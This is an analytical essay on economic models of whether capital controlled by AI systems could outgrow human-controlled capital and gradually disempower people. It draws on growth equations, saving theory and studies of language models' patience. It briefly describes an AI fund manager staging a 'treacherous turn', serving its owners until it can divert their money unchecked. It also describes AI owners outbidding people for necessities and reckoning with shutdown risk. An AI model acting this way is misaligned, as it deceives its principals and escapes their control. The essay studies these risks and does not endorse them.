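# Why AI-controlled capital might compound faster than human-controlled capital

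## What AI-controlled capital is and how a growth gap changes shares of wealth

Capital is wealth that produces more wealth, such as machines, buildings, land, patents and software, along with the shares and bonds that give their holders a claim on such things. Human owners decide what nearly all of it is used for, directly or through companies, funds and governments. Some writers on AI risk expect AI systems to start directing part of the world's capital toward ends that no person chose. They expect that part to grow faster than the rest, so that even a small AI share would eventually become nearly all of the world's capital. How far this claim holds depends on what would make AI-controlled capital grow faster, and on whether people could make their own wealth grow in the same way.

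The outcome would matter even if no AI system stole anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden seizure of power or any coordination between AI systems. It starts from the premise that economies serve people largely because they depend on people's labour and spending. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has taken around 60% of GDP for over a century, so firms have to sell what people want and pay people to make it. If AI takes over the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and production can shift toward purposes that have little to do with them. In the milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", people stay prosperous and may even grow richer while AI systems control a growing share of the world's resources. In "absolute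 disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until some people cannot afford necessities in an economy that looks rich by the usual measures.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI, and notes that in one of them people never challenge the AI systems that run society. A shift in shares of wealth would not by itself make human disempowerment permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. A legislature that could still tax or confiscate AI wealth would have such a means, even if AI systems controlled 90% of all capital.

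### Who controls the wealth

Legal title is a poor guide to whether humans or AI systems control capital. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2014) instead treats a resource as controlled by the values it serves. Along similar lines, AI-controlled capital is wealth that an AI system decides how to use, for goals that no human owner has set or could change, whoever holds legal title. Human-controlled capital is wealth that serves the goals of human owners, including wealth that AI systems manage on their behalf.

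Consider a fund of $10 million. An AI system might own it outright, with no person behind it who could redirect the money. Kulveit and colleagues mention the possibility that some AI systems "effectively own themselves", and a fund of this sort would clearly be AI-controlled. (Whether the law would allow it is a separate matter.)

Now suppose a family owns the fund and an AI system makes every trade. If the money still goes where the family wants it to go, the fund is human-controlled, even if the family understands none of the trades, because the family set the goal and can change it.

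A fund is AI-controlled if an AI system manages it for the family in name only. The account is in the family's name and they receive quarterly statements, but the system uses the money for some other purpose, and the family either cannot tell or cannot stop it.

A recent legal proposal shows how people could own capital that AI systems control. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The human owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, allowing it to direct the company to do anything the law permits. Arbel and colleagues say that AI systems already pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users, and they expect an established A-corp's goals to generally match those of its top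 AI managers. An A-corp whose manager obeyed the owner would be human-controlled capital. If the manager pursued other goals and the owner could not correct it, the A-corp would be AI-controlled capital, even though its entry in the company register would be the same.

This makes the AI-controlled share hard to measure. An AI manager might serve its owners faithfully for years, then stop once it no longer needed their consent, which safety researchers call a "treacherous turn". Until then, its accounts would look like those of any other good manager. Some funds are also likely to be only partly under AI control. If a manager diverts 2% of a fund to other ends, only that 2% has left human control.

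### The growth equation

How fast a stock of wealth grows depends on three quantities, each a fraction of the wealth per year:

g = r − c − t

The return, r, is what a unit of capital earns in a year after wear and running costs. The spending rate, c, is the share of wealth the owner spends each year on anything other than investment. The share that goes to taxes and losses is t. An owner with $1 million who earns 6%, spends $30,000 and loses $10,000 to taxes and accidents ends the year 2% richer.

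Running costs need to be separated carefully from spending when the owner is a machine. In UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, the economist Anton Korinek says that "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", and that the economic function is the same. Electricity that keeps a trading system earning is a running cost, so it is already subtracted in r. Computing that an AI system does for its own purposes, and that earns nothing, is spending. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy devoted almost entirely to such computing, and an AI owner that used its wealth this way would have a high c. Counting an item as spending instead of a running cost changes the explanation of g but not g itself.

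Christiano notes that if the world's wealth grows by 2% a year before losses and accidents destroy 1% of it, the net growth rate is 1%. If someone else gains what an owner loses, the amount counts toward both the loser's t and the gainer's return.

The equation leaves out wages, which matter for people. Someone whose salary covers their spending draws nothing from savings, so their c is zero, and someone who saves part of their salary has a negative c. Wages therefore raise the growth rate of human-controlled capital for as long as people earn them. The effect is large at present. By Christiano's rough figures, someone who owns 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of world output, because most output goes to workers.

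### From growth rates to shares

The growth gap is the yearly growth rate of AI-controlled capital minus that of human-controlled capital. If the gap stays constant and growth compounds continuously, then after T years

AI wealth ÷ human wealth = starting ratio × e^(gap × T)

where e is about 2.718. The two growth rates enter only through their difference, so anything that raises or lowers both equally drops out. This bears on an old reason for thinking that fortunes cannot run away from everyone else. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argues that piling up capital used to push interest rates down and wages up, which kept inequality from this source in check. A lower interest rate that hits both kinds of capital alike does nothing to the gap. Higher wages do narrow it, because they go to people.

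Suppose that AI systems start with 1% of all wealth and humans hold the other 99%. If the gap is the difference between their annual growth rates, the two hold equal wealth after T years, when e^(gap × T) = 99. T is therefore ln 99 ÷ gap, or about 4.6 divided by the gap.

| Growth gap (points a year) | Years from 1% to 10% of wealth | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
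| 0.5 | 480 | 920 | 1,840 |
| 2 | 120 | 230 | 460 |
| 20 | 12 | 23 | 46 |

(Yearly compounding changes the figures a little. Wealth that grows by 25% a year catches up with wealth that grows by 5% in about 26 years, where the formula gives 23.)

The claim that AI capital would grow faster is almost uninformative without the size of the gap, because the times in the table vary so widely. If AI capital grew half a percentage point a year faster, it would take 920 years to reach half of all wealth, and no one can assume that property, taxation and AI itself would stay the same for that long. With a gap of 20 points, it would get there within a working life. The early years of that rise would give little warning, because the AI share would take 12 years to go from 1% to 10% and only 11 more to reach half.

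The starting share has a limited effect on how long AI systems would need to reach parity, because the time depends on the logarithm of the ratio of human-controlled to AI-controlled wealth. Starting with 0.01% of wealth instead of 1%, a hundred times less, would only double the time. The claim that even a tiny AI share could grow to nearly all wealth is sound in this respect, but it requires the growth gap to last the whole time.

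People need not get poorer as their share of wealth falls. Suppose human-controlled capital grows at 2% a year and AI-controlled capital at 4%. When the two are equal after 230 years, human-controlled wealth is about 99 times its starting value. A person who looked only at their own bank balance would have no reason to notice this shift, which is relative disempowerment in the sense used by Kulveit and colleagues.

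Growth gaps already exist between groups of people. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest 0.001% of people, fewer than 60,000, held almost 4% of the world's wealth in 1995 and hold over 6% today. This means the group's wealth grew roughly 1.5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. That gap probably overstates how fast any given fortune pulled ahead, because newcomers who grew rich quickly replace people who drop out of the group. If the same gap continued, the group would need around 180 more years to own half of all wealth. A gap of 20 points would be about 13 times as large.

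### Lasting advantages and single gains

Suppose an AI system with 1% of all wealth finds a way to double its wealth once, then grows no faster than anyone else. The ratio of its wealth to human wealth rises from 1:99 to 2:99, so its share rises to just under 2% and stays there. It would have to multiply its wealth by 99 to reach parity through a single gain. A growth advantage of 2 percentage points a year would be hard to detect when comparing two funds over a few years, but it doubles the ratio every 35 years for as long as it lasts. If the AI system had both, the one-time doubling would bring parity forward from year 230 to about year 195.

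A large growth gap that soon closes also produces a one-time gain. If AI-controlled capital grew 20 points faster for five years and people then caught up, the ratio of AI-controlled to human-controlled capital would rise by a factor of e, and the AI share would settle at about 2.7%. The gain depends on the size of the advantage multiplied by the time others take to match it. But an AI system that always had the newest technique a year before anybody else would have a lasting advantage, even if people copied each technique in turn.

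A one-time advantage can still be serious if it is large enough, and it is not always clear whether an advantage will recur. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) accepted that AI systems might get a "one-time advantage" from caring more about the distant future than people do. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, was not sure the advantage would come only once, and added that even a one-time advantage could make people lose much of what the future might have held.

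There is also some historical evidence against a lasting gap. In a June 2026 conversation, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that a few agents intent on accumulating wealth would be enough to determine the direction of the whole economy, because their part of it grows so much faster. Trammell, one of the guests, agreed that such people have existed and still do, but said they have not taken over because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. In the equation, this means c stayed low for one lifetime and then rose.

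Writers have proposed four sources of a growth gap that might last longer. An AI owner with no household to support could reinvest everything it earns, which would lower c. The owner of one skilled AI worker or manager can copy it for the price of the computing, which raises r by reducing the cost of skilled work. Systems that operate faster than people could earn and reinvest more times a year, which would also raise r. Better investment strategies would raise r too, and might lower t by avoiding ruinous losses. Kulveit and colleagues list copying, speed and better decisions among the pressures that lead ordinary firms to adopt AI. Those firms have human owners, so wherever people use the same systems on the same terms, the higher return raises both growth rates equally and the gap doesn't change. Reinvestment could still create a gap, because it depends on what the owner wants the wealth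 for.

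## Reinvesting everything and consuming nothing

People spend some of what their capital earns, while an owner who never spends keeps all of it. Christiano based his early model of wealth on this difference and published it on his blog Rational Altruist on 14 May 2014. In the model, this year's resources produce next year's, and whoever controls the old resources controls the new ones. Owners who care mostly about the future invest everything. The rest spend part of what they have, so their share falls each year until extremely patient owners hold nearly all of the world's resources. Shares then stop changing because the remaining owners all save at the same rate.

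Christiano called this model "empirically untenable" as a description of the past. The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago tells us very little about who is rich now. He put this down mainly to human labour. People are the most important resource in the world, and owning a lot today gives nobody control over the next generation of people. Children do not reliably share their parents' values. Most income goes to workers, so owners who reinvested every cent would still lose influence unless they also captured a similar share of wages. Owners also die, and the managers who take over never have quite the same aims. (Taxes and confiscation cut large fortunes down as well.)

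Cheap machine intelligence would weaken these obstacles. An owner could choose the machines' values, would collect their earnings, and could appoint a machine manager that would not die or change its aims. Christiano concluded that a world with human-level AI might well follow the naive model. But a family with a loyal AI manager would benefit from these changes too. Patient owners' wealth outgrows that of others in the model, whether those owners are people or AI systems, so the model is not evidence that AI systems will be the patient owners.

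### Ramsey's conjecture

Economists had reached a similar result much earlier. At the end of a 1928 paper on saving, the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey guessed that a society whose members differ in impatience would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Impatience here means the yearly rate, ρ (rho), at which a person discounts future benefits. At ρ = 2%, a benefit a year away counts for about 2% less than the same benefit today.

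People build up wealth when the return on capital is above their rate of time preference, ρ, and run it down when the return is below ρ. As savers accumulate capital, its return falls until it equals the ρ of the most patient person. If that person's ρ is 1% and everyone else's is 3%, the return settles at 1%, and everyone else spends down their capital until they eventually have none.

The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. He assumed that nobody could go into debt and considered only steady states, in which wealth and prices no longer change. He found exactly one, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. Truman Bewley's 1982 model allowed borrowing, and in it everyone but the most patient consumes nothing after some finite time.

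Becker's proof left open whether an economy would ever reach his steady state. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that it would if time runs continuously. From some date onward, the most patient household owns everything, even if it started with no capital. The claim can fail in models that divide time into separate periods, as most earlier work did. In one example, the impatient households' wealth never settles at zero, and in another, the most patient household keeps running out of capital. The continuous version is probably the better guide because people can change their spending on any day, but it assumes that households live forever and foresee all future wages and returns.

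An AI owner that spent nothing would save even more than Ramsey's thrifty class, who live well on their interest. In the economy that Mitra and Sorger describe, it would keep adding capital until the return fell to zero, and anyone who was at all impatient would run down their wealth along the way. The people who lose out in Becker's model still have wages, but Christiano expects cheap machine intelligence to push wages below subsistence, so people without capital could not live on what they earned from work.

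Economists have also found conditions under which less patient owners keep some capital. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models an economy that new people keep entering with no wealth. Depending on the details, the most patient people may still end up with all the capital, or others may hold some too. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital is enough to leave the less patient with a share. The likely reason is that newcomers keep capital scarce, which holds the return above the most patient owner's ρ, so that someone slightly less patient can also accumulate. This would mainly help people who were almost as patient as the AI systems.

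Mortality has a similar effect. In *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998), some owners die each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random. Patient people are richer on average, but they never end up with everything. This resembles Christiano's point about children's values, and it would not protect people from an AI owner that never died. *On impatience, temptation and Ramsey's conjecture* (Drugeon and Wigniolle, 2017) also finds that less patient owners commonly keep some wealth when self-control lowers their utility.

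Something like Ramsey's process may already have occurred among people. Stefanski and Trew (2019) note that patience tends to run in families and that patient people have more children. They argue that patient families have therefore become a growing share of the population, and that this helps explain why interest rates have fallen over thousands of years. If they are right, the process has been extremely slow among people.

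### How large the gap would be

The theorems don't give a number of years. To calculate one, we need to know how much people who live on capital would choose to spend, which depends on ρ and on a second quantity, θ (theta). θ measures how strongly a person prefers steady consumption over time. When spending doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if θ = 1 and by three quarters if θ = 2. A person with a high θ who expects to be much richer later sees little point in saving now.

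The growth rate follows from the saving conditions in Mitra and Sorger's model. On the best plan, an owner gains nothing by moving a dollar of spending from today to a little later. Waiting earns the return r. It also costs ρ, because the benefit comes later, and it costs θ times the growth rate of spending, because an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person. The gain and the costs balance when

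r = ρ + θ × growth rate of spending

so spending grows at (r − ρ) ÷ θ. If the return is constant and the owner has no wages, the best plan is to spend a fixed fraction of wealth each year, and wealth then grows at the same rate as spending. An AI owner that spends nothing grows at r. Leaving taxes aside, the growth gap is

gap = r − (r − ρ) ÷ θ

which is simply the human owner's spending rate, c. With ρ = 2%, the gaps are as follows. The years in brackets are the time AI-controlled capital would take to go from 1% to half of all wealth.

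| θ | Return of 5% | Return of 20% | Return of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points (230 years) | 2 points (230 years) | 2 points (230 years) |
| 2 | 3.5 points (131 years) | 11 points (42 years) | 26 points (18 years) |
| 5 | 4.4 points (104 years) | 16.4 points (28 years) | 40.4 points (11 years) |

At ordinary returns, θ makes a fairly small difference, and a shift in shares takes a century or more. At the very high returns some people expect from advanced AI, θ determines nearly the whole gap, though whether returns could stay that high as capital accumulates is a separate problem. If θ is below 1, higher returns narrow the gap instead. With θ = 0.5, the gap is 1 percentage point at a 3% return and zero at 4%, because at that return the owner would put off spending forever.

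The 26-point gap would not feel like a loss to the people whose wealth grew more slowly. Someone with $1 million would be spending $260,000 a year while their wealth grew by 24%. By the time AI systems owned half of all wealth, human-controlled wealth would have grown about seventyfold.

It's unclear which value of θ to use. Economists often use one number for both the desire for smooth consumption and the dislike of risk, and estimates of risk aversion around 5 are not unusual. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) obtained 5.3 from advice given by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and described it as within the range of standard estimates. But someone can strongly dislike risk and still be willing to delay consumption, so a risk-aversion figure may overstate θ. The right-hand column also extends the formula well beyond the data, since nobody has observed ordinary savers earning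 50% a year for decades.

The formula may overstate spending at high returns. The rich tend to save more than the poor, a pattern that Trammell cites from Thomas Piketty's work on inequality, so people who became 70 times richer might not keep spending a quarter of their wealth each year. Many people also follow rules of thumb. In simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, more than 98% of the yearly withdrawals that GPT-5.2 recommended to retired people were 4% of their assets or less. If human owners spent 4% a year whatever the return, their wealth would grow 4 points a year slower than that of an AI that spent nothing, even at a return of 50%, and AI systems would need 115 years to go from 1% of all capital to half.

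### What an AI system would spend

All these figures assume that the AI owner spends nothing on consumption. Upkeep such as computing and electricity doesn't count as consumption, because r already accounts for it. Upkeep takes a larger share of a small fortune, since a system that has to run all day costs about the same whether it manages $10,000 or $10 million. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) uses its title as the name for AI systems that can pay for their own operation without human involvement, and describes them as an emerging prospect. Such a system can accumulate capital only once it earns more than its upkeep.

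*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents' upkeep exceeded their earnings. Zhang and Shang placed the agents in groups of six, gave each one 38 units of "energy", and deducted 3 units a day plus a small amount for every call to its language model. Agents earned energy by solving cybersecurity problems and stopped permanently when they ran out. Across the 12 main runs, they earned 944 units, while the daily deduction alone came to roughly 2,400. The agents were using up their starting capital, so their other spending made little difference to their growth.

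The agents in those runs did give away some of their resources, making 86 transfers to one another worth about 135 units. Some transfers kept an agent running when it could not have covered the next day's charge. In separate runs where agents could run out of energy without consequence, they made almost no transfers. Some of the transfers were loans, which a patient investor might also make, but the agents still did not put all their scarce resources into their own growth.

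The early idea that a machine investor has an edge because it takes nothing for itself confuses saving on management fees with reinvesting more of the returns. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) pointed out that hedge fund managers get very rich by skimming money off the top, and that an investor that didn't would have an advantage. That is true, but the essay's example is a fund that invests people's money and returns more to them. Lower fees would raise those customers' returns too, so they wouldn't make the machine's own capital grow faster than theirs.

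An AI system with final goals beyond owning things must eventually spend wealth on them, and the wealth it spends stops compounding. When it spends depends on the goal. If it wants to produce as much of something as possible, no matter when, it does better by waiting as long as the return is positive, and it might reinvest everything for centuries. If it wants to change something this year, it has to spend the money this year.

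The risk of losing its wealth also gives an AI system less reason to save. Suppose it expects a 10% chance each year that someone will shut it down and take its wealth. It should then discount the future by about 10 percentage points a year on top of any impatience it already has. With θ = 1, it would spend at least 10% of its wealth a year, compared with 2% for the human owner in the table's first row, and human-controlled capital would grow faster. Extreme saving would make sense for an AI owner only if it were fairly secure.

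Competition could favour systems that reinvest even if few of them do so at first. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, modelled families of AI systems in which some copies use part of their resources to serve people and others put everything into making more copies. Serving people slows a family's growth, so in ordinary times the families that do it shrink relative to the others. This can change when a shared failure hits a whole family at once and people choose which systems to restore. If people mostly restore the copies that served them, some service acts as insurance, and the families that provide it grow fastest in the long run. In the model, this advantage disappears if people are bad at telling which systems helped, or if the systems become good enough at restoring themselves. The result comes from a mathematical model rather than observations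 of real AI systems, but it gives a reason to expect low spending even if no AI is designed to be patient.

### How patient language models are

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard questionnaire that offers a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The models discounted the future 3 to 8 times less steeply than people do. By the questionnaire's scale, they treated $100 a year away as worth roughly $40 to $60 today, compared with about $17 for people. This suggests that models are more patient than people in this kind of test. But the answers are useless for estimating ρ for a large fortune, because no serious investor, human or machine, discounts the future as steeply as either group did.

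The models' patience was also unstable. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues let models reason in writing first, a smaller model became less patient and a larger one became more patient. They also offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, sometimes with a deadline that only the six-month payment could meet. About half the time, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the payment that would arrive too late. Only leading commercial models, among them Anthropic's Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and the smaller Claude models did so using a crude rule that failed over longer periods. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly reports that most models' choices between sooner and later money did not fit any consistent way of discounting.

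Financial advice gives a somewhat better test, because the amounts are realistic and the choices add up over a lifetime. Choukhmane and colleagues had about 1,000 American adults write requests for advice on spending and investing, then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's answers every year. A standard economic model matched the resulting savings with a yearly discount factor of 1.034, or a ρ of about −3.3%. A factor above 1 means that the future counts for more than the present. The factor was 1.054 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.032 for GPT-5.6 Terra. When the researchers wrote a more detailed request themselves, GPT-5.2's factor dropped to 0.99, an ordinary level of patience for a human.

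People who took this advice would save more, so it could narrow the gap, though not by much. With ρ = −3.3% and θ = 5.3, the formula gives a spending rate of 3.4% at a 5% return. Raising ρ to 2% gives 4.4%, so even extraordinary patience adds only one percentage point of growth when the preference for smooth consumption is this strong. The advice was also meant for human households, and might reflect a habit of telling people to save more than they need because they are expected to fall short. It is therefore weak evidence of what GPT-5.2 would do with its own money.

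The evidence on that question is thin. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt emphasized the future. The models that handled such prompts correctly were also future-oriented when deciding for themselves as AI. But the questions were hypothetical, and a model may answer that way because people have written so much about patient machines.

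Developers may be able to set a model's patience directly. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) describes adding a signal to a model's internal activity. The researchers derived the signal from answers about short-term and long-term plans, and it also shifted the model's advice on whether to take money now or later. If patience is this easy to adjust, a human owner can have an AI manager as patient as any AI owner, though it would be harder to keep the human owner from withdrawing the money.

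### One shift or a new one every generation

In his 2019 post on strategy-stealing, Christiano treated saving as a one-time gain. Suppose AI systems own 1% of all resources and devote all of it to the long-run future, while people devote a tenth of theirs. AI systems then hold about 9% of the resources devoted to the future (1 part, compared with 9.9 parts held by people). He expects saving to cause no further change in that share, because the tenth that people set aside can also be invested and grows as fast as the AI systems' wealth.

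In the formula, by contrast, people fall behind every year. The two accounts differ on whether people keep to their decision. If they lock away a tenth of their wealth and reinvest all its earnings, Christiano is right and the shift happens once. If each generation instead inherits the fund, spends nine tenths of it and passes on the rest, the ratio of AI to human wealth grows tenfold each time. AI systems' share would rise from 1% to about 9% after one generation and to about half after two. If a generation lasts 30 years, that is a growth gap of nearly 8 percentage points a year. People often revise such plans, because it is always easier to agree to start saving next year than to start now.

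Only some people would need to reinvest everything to limit the AI share of wealth. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of wealth and never spend, and the owners of a tenth of human-controlled capital never spend either. Everyone else's share shrinks toward zero, and the AI share levels off at about 9%. If those owners hold only 1% of human-controlled capital, AI systems end up with half of all wealth, and if they hold 0.1%, AI systems end up with 91%. The richest 0.001% of people hold over 6% of the world's wealth, so they could by themselves keep the AI share to around 14% by reinvesting everything.

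Trusts and foundations can already save this way, though the law limits some of them. A machine manager that kept to its founder's aims could guard against heirs and trustees who would rather spend the money, whether that founder was a human or an AI system.

People may also have a reason to save more before advanced AI arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that households that are richer at that point will control more of the AI labour that follows. Much of the extra saving helps one household at another's expense, but if AI systems are competing for the same resources, it also strengthens people as a group.

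The wealth of an AI owner that spends nothing could therefore outgrow that of most people, even if human-controlled capital as a whole kept pace. A few very patient owners and trusts would hold the human share, and most living people might own almost none of it.

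## Whether returns hold up as capital accumulates

An owner who reinvests everything can end up with most of an economy's income only if the new capital keeps earning good returns. So far, when capital has grown faster than the workforce, each unit of it has earned less, because machines needed people to run them. Two workers gain a lot from their first two hammers and very little from a third. Wages also rise as capital grows, since each worker has more tools.

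The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily firms can use capital in place of labour. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 5% more machines per worker when σ is 0.5 and about 20% more when σ is 2. When σ is below 1, extra capital lowers the return so quickly that capital's share of income falls. The share rises if σ is above 1, in which case economists call capital and labour gross substitutes.

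Take an economy that produces 100 a year with capital worth 400. Owners of capital receive 40, a return of 10% before wear, and workers receive 60. If capital doubles and the number of workers stays the same, the outcome depends on σ:

| σ | Output | Income of capital owners | Wages | Return before wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 125 | 31 | 94 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 132 | 53 | 79 | 6.6% |
| 2 | 136 | 66 | 70 | 8.2% |

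With σ = 0.5, the owners have twice as much capital and less income than before.

Now suppose that σ is 0.5, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that an AI owner in this economy never spends anything. It adds machines until one more would earn only enough to replace itself, which happens when total capital reaches about 676. If people save 5% of their wages and spend 3% of their wealth each year, human-controlled capital settles at about 143. The AI owner then holds 79% of all capital, but its return after wear is zero, and workers receive 72% of output. The growth gap has closed because savings from wages replace what people spend. (If people saved none of their wages, as in Becker's model, the AI owner would hold all the capital.)

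An AK economy has no such limit. Output is a fixed multiple, A, of the capital stock, K, because machines can do all the work of running and building more machines. Suppose $100 of robots produces $30 of goods a year, new robots included, and loses $10 to wear. The return is 20% whether the world has a thousand robots or a trillion. An AI owner that reinvests everything increases its wealth by 20% a year, people who spend 4% of their wealth each year increase theirs by 16%, and the gap stays at 4 points. After a while, savings from wages hardly matter, because they are tiny compared with fortunes that double every four or five years.

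### *Capital in the 22nd Century*

Trammell and Patel argue that AI will eventually bring about an economy of this kind. They start from a claim the French economist Thomas Piketty made in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. He argued that inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more and earn higher returns, and that only shocks such as large wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt this growth. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

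Piketty's account of the past holds only if σ was above 1. Trammell and Patel compare capital to water in a desert where a few people own every oasis. An owner who digs another oasis earns more. If all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises, so the owners lose income and everybody else gains.

Several kinds of evidence suggest that capital has not easily replaced labour. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20% and 40%, which would be a coincidence if the two were easy to substitute. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, as one would expect if labour was the scarce input. Growth in the leading economies has also been roughly steady for centuries, but if substitution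 were easy, each technical advance could have raised the growth rate permanently.

Two reviews of direct estimates also put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor below 1, though they differ widely on how far below. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run figure for the whole US economy between 0.45 and 0.87. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Correcting for publication bias and two problems of method lowered their average from 0.9 to 0.3.

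Piketty's evidence on the other side came from Britain and France. Both had less capital relative to output in the mid-20th century than before or since, yet capital's share of income dipped when it should have risen. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. War damage may also have left workers short of machines, so owners could rebuild for a while without lowering returns.

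These estimates count heavily against Piketty's account of history, but they all come from economies whose machines needed people, so we can't use them to predict how machines that did every job would affect returns. Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that capital is abundant and machines can make every good or a close substitute for it. People might still work, possibly for high wages, but production would no longer require them. Robots would stay useful as they multiplied, and the share of income going to their owners would approach 100%. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic models, likewise found that fully automating production would sharply raise growth and lower labour's share of income.

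Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, the US figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for ownership of public shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Differences in saving rates would make income even more unequal, and a family that spent its fortune could not earn it back by working.

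Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would go to people who start richest, are most patient, follow the Kelly rule (a formula for the fastest long-run growth) most closely when investing, and are most willing and able to commit to saving and investing this way. They have human heirs and charitable trusts in mind. An AI owner would probably start poor but could meet the other conditions. Trammell and Patel note that AI agents may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy. They don't expect investing talent to matter for long, since everyone with the same budget could buy the same AI advice.

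### How high returns must stay

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income could rise a great deal, but argues that a share near 100% requires much more than easy substitution of capital for labour. Unless capital replaces labour perfectly, capital would have to grow without limit. People stop adding to it once the return before depreciation falls below the depreciation rate plus the reward they want for waiting. With 30% depreciation on AI hardware and 3% for waiting, that threshold is 33%. Returns would have to stay above it no matter how much capital accumulated. Otherwise accumulation stops at some finite level, with capital receiving perhaps 70% or 80% of income.

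The objection's logic holds in the economy with σ = 2. As capital grows, its return before wear falls from 10% toward 4%. With 5% wear and 3% impatience, people need a return of at least 8%, so they would stop adding capital when it reached 2.25 times its starting level and received half of all income. An AI owner with no impatience would need only 5%, so it would keep adding capital until the stock reached 36 times its starting level and received 80% of income. Once capital passed 2.25 times its starting level, the return would be too low to persuade people to hold on to their wealth, but the AI owner would still be accumulating. Albrecht's condition therefore limits capital's share of income more than it limits the AI share of capital.

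The 33% figure is also hard to defend as a permanent threshold. Most of the 30% is obsolescence, meaning that a chip loses value because next year's chips are better. Albrecht puts physical decay at perhaps 5%. If progress stopped, so would obsolescence, and the threshold would fall to about 8%. Continued progress would keep the threshold high, but it would also make new machines more productive, which would help returns stay above it.

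### Land, energy and work that needs people

Robots also need land, energy and minerals, and nobody can accumulate land the way they accumulate robots. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) found that natural resources account for less than 5% of the world's income, and that this share showed no trend over half a century in which the population doubled. Trammell and Patel infer that it may be a long time before resources hold back growth. But they expect the share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world.

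In a fast-growing economy, that time could be fairly short. Suppose resources keep a constant 5% of income. Each doubling of capital then lowers the return before wear by about 3.4%, so a thousandfold increase lowers it from 30% to 21%. At 20% growth a year, capital grows a thousandfold in less than 40 years. With a saving gap of 4 points, AI systems would take 115 years to go from 1% of capital to half. By then, steady growth of 16% to 20% would have multiplied total capital about 200 million times, cutting the return before wear to under 12%. An AK economy therefore poorly describes any period long enough for a small growth gap to change who owns most capital.

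Falling returns alone would not protect the human share, because they slow the growth of both human and AI wealth. If wages had already become negligible, people who spent 4% of their wealth each year would keep losing wealth relative to an AI owner that spent nothing, even in an economy that had stopped growing. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that scarce resources can lead to stagnation and a collapse in wages at the same time. Landowners could live on the rising rents if they kept their land.

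Tasks that only people can do would protect them better. If such tasks are essential, human work becomes scarce as cheap machines make everything else plentiful. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect labour in this case to keep a substantial share of income in the long run, though inequality could rise for a long time first.

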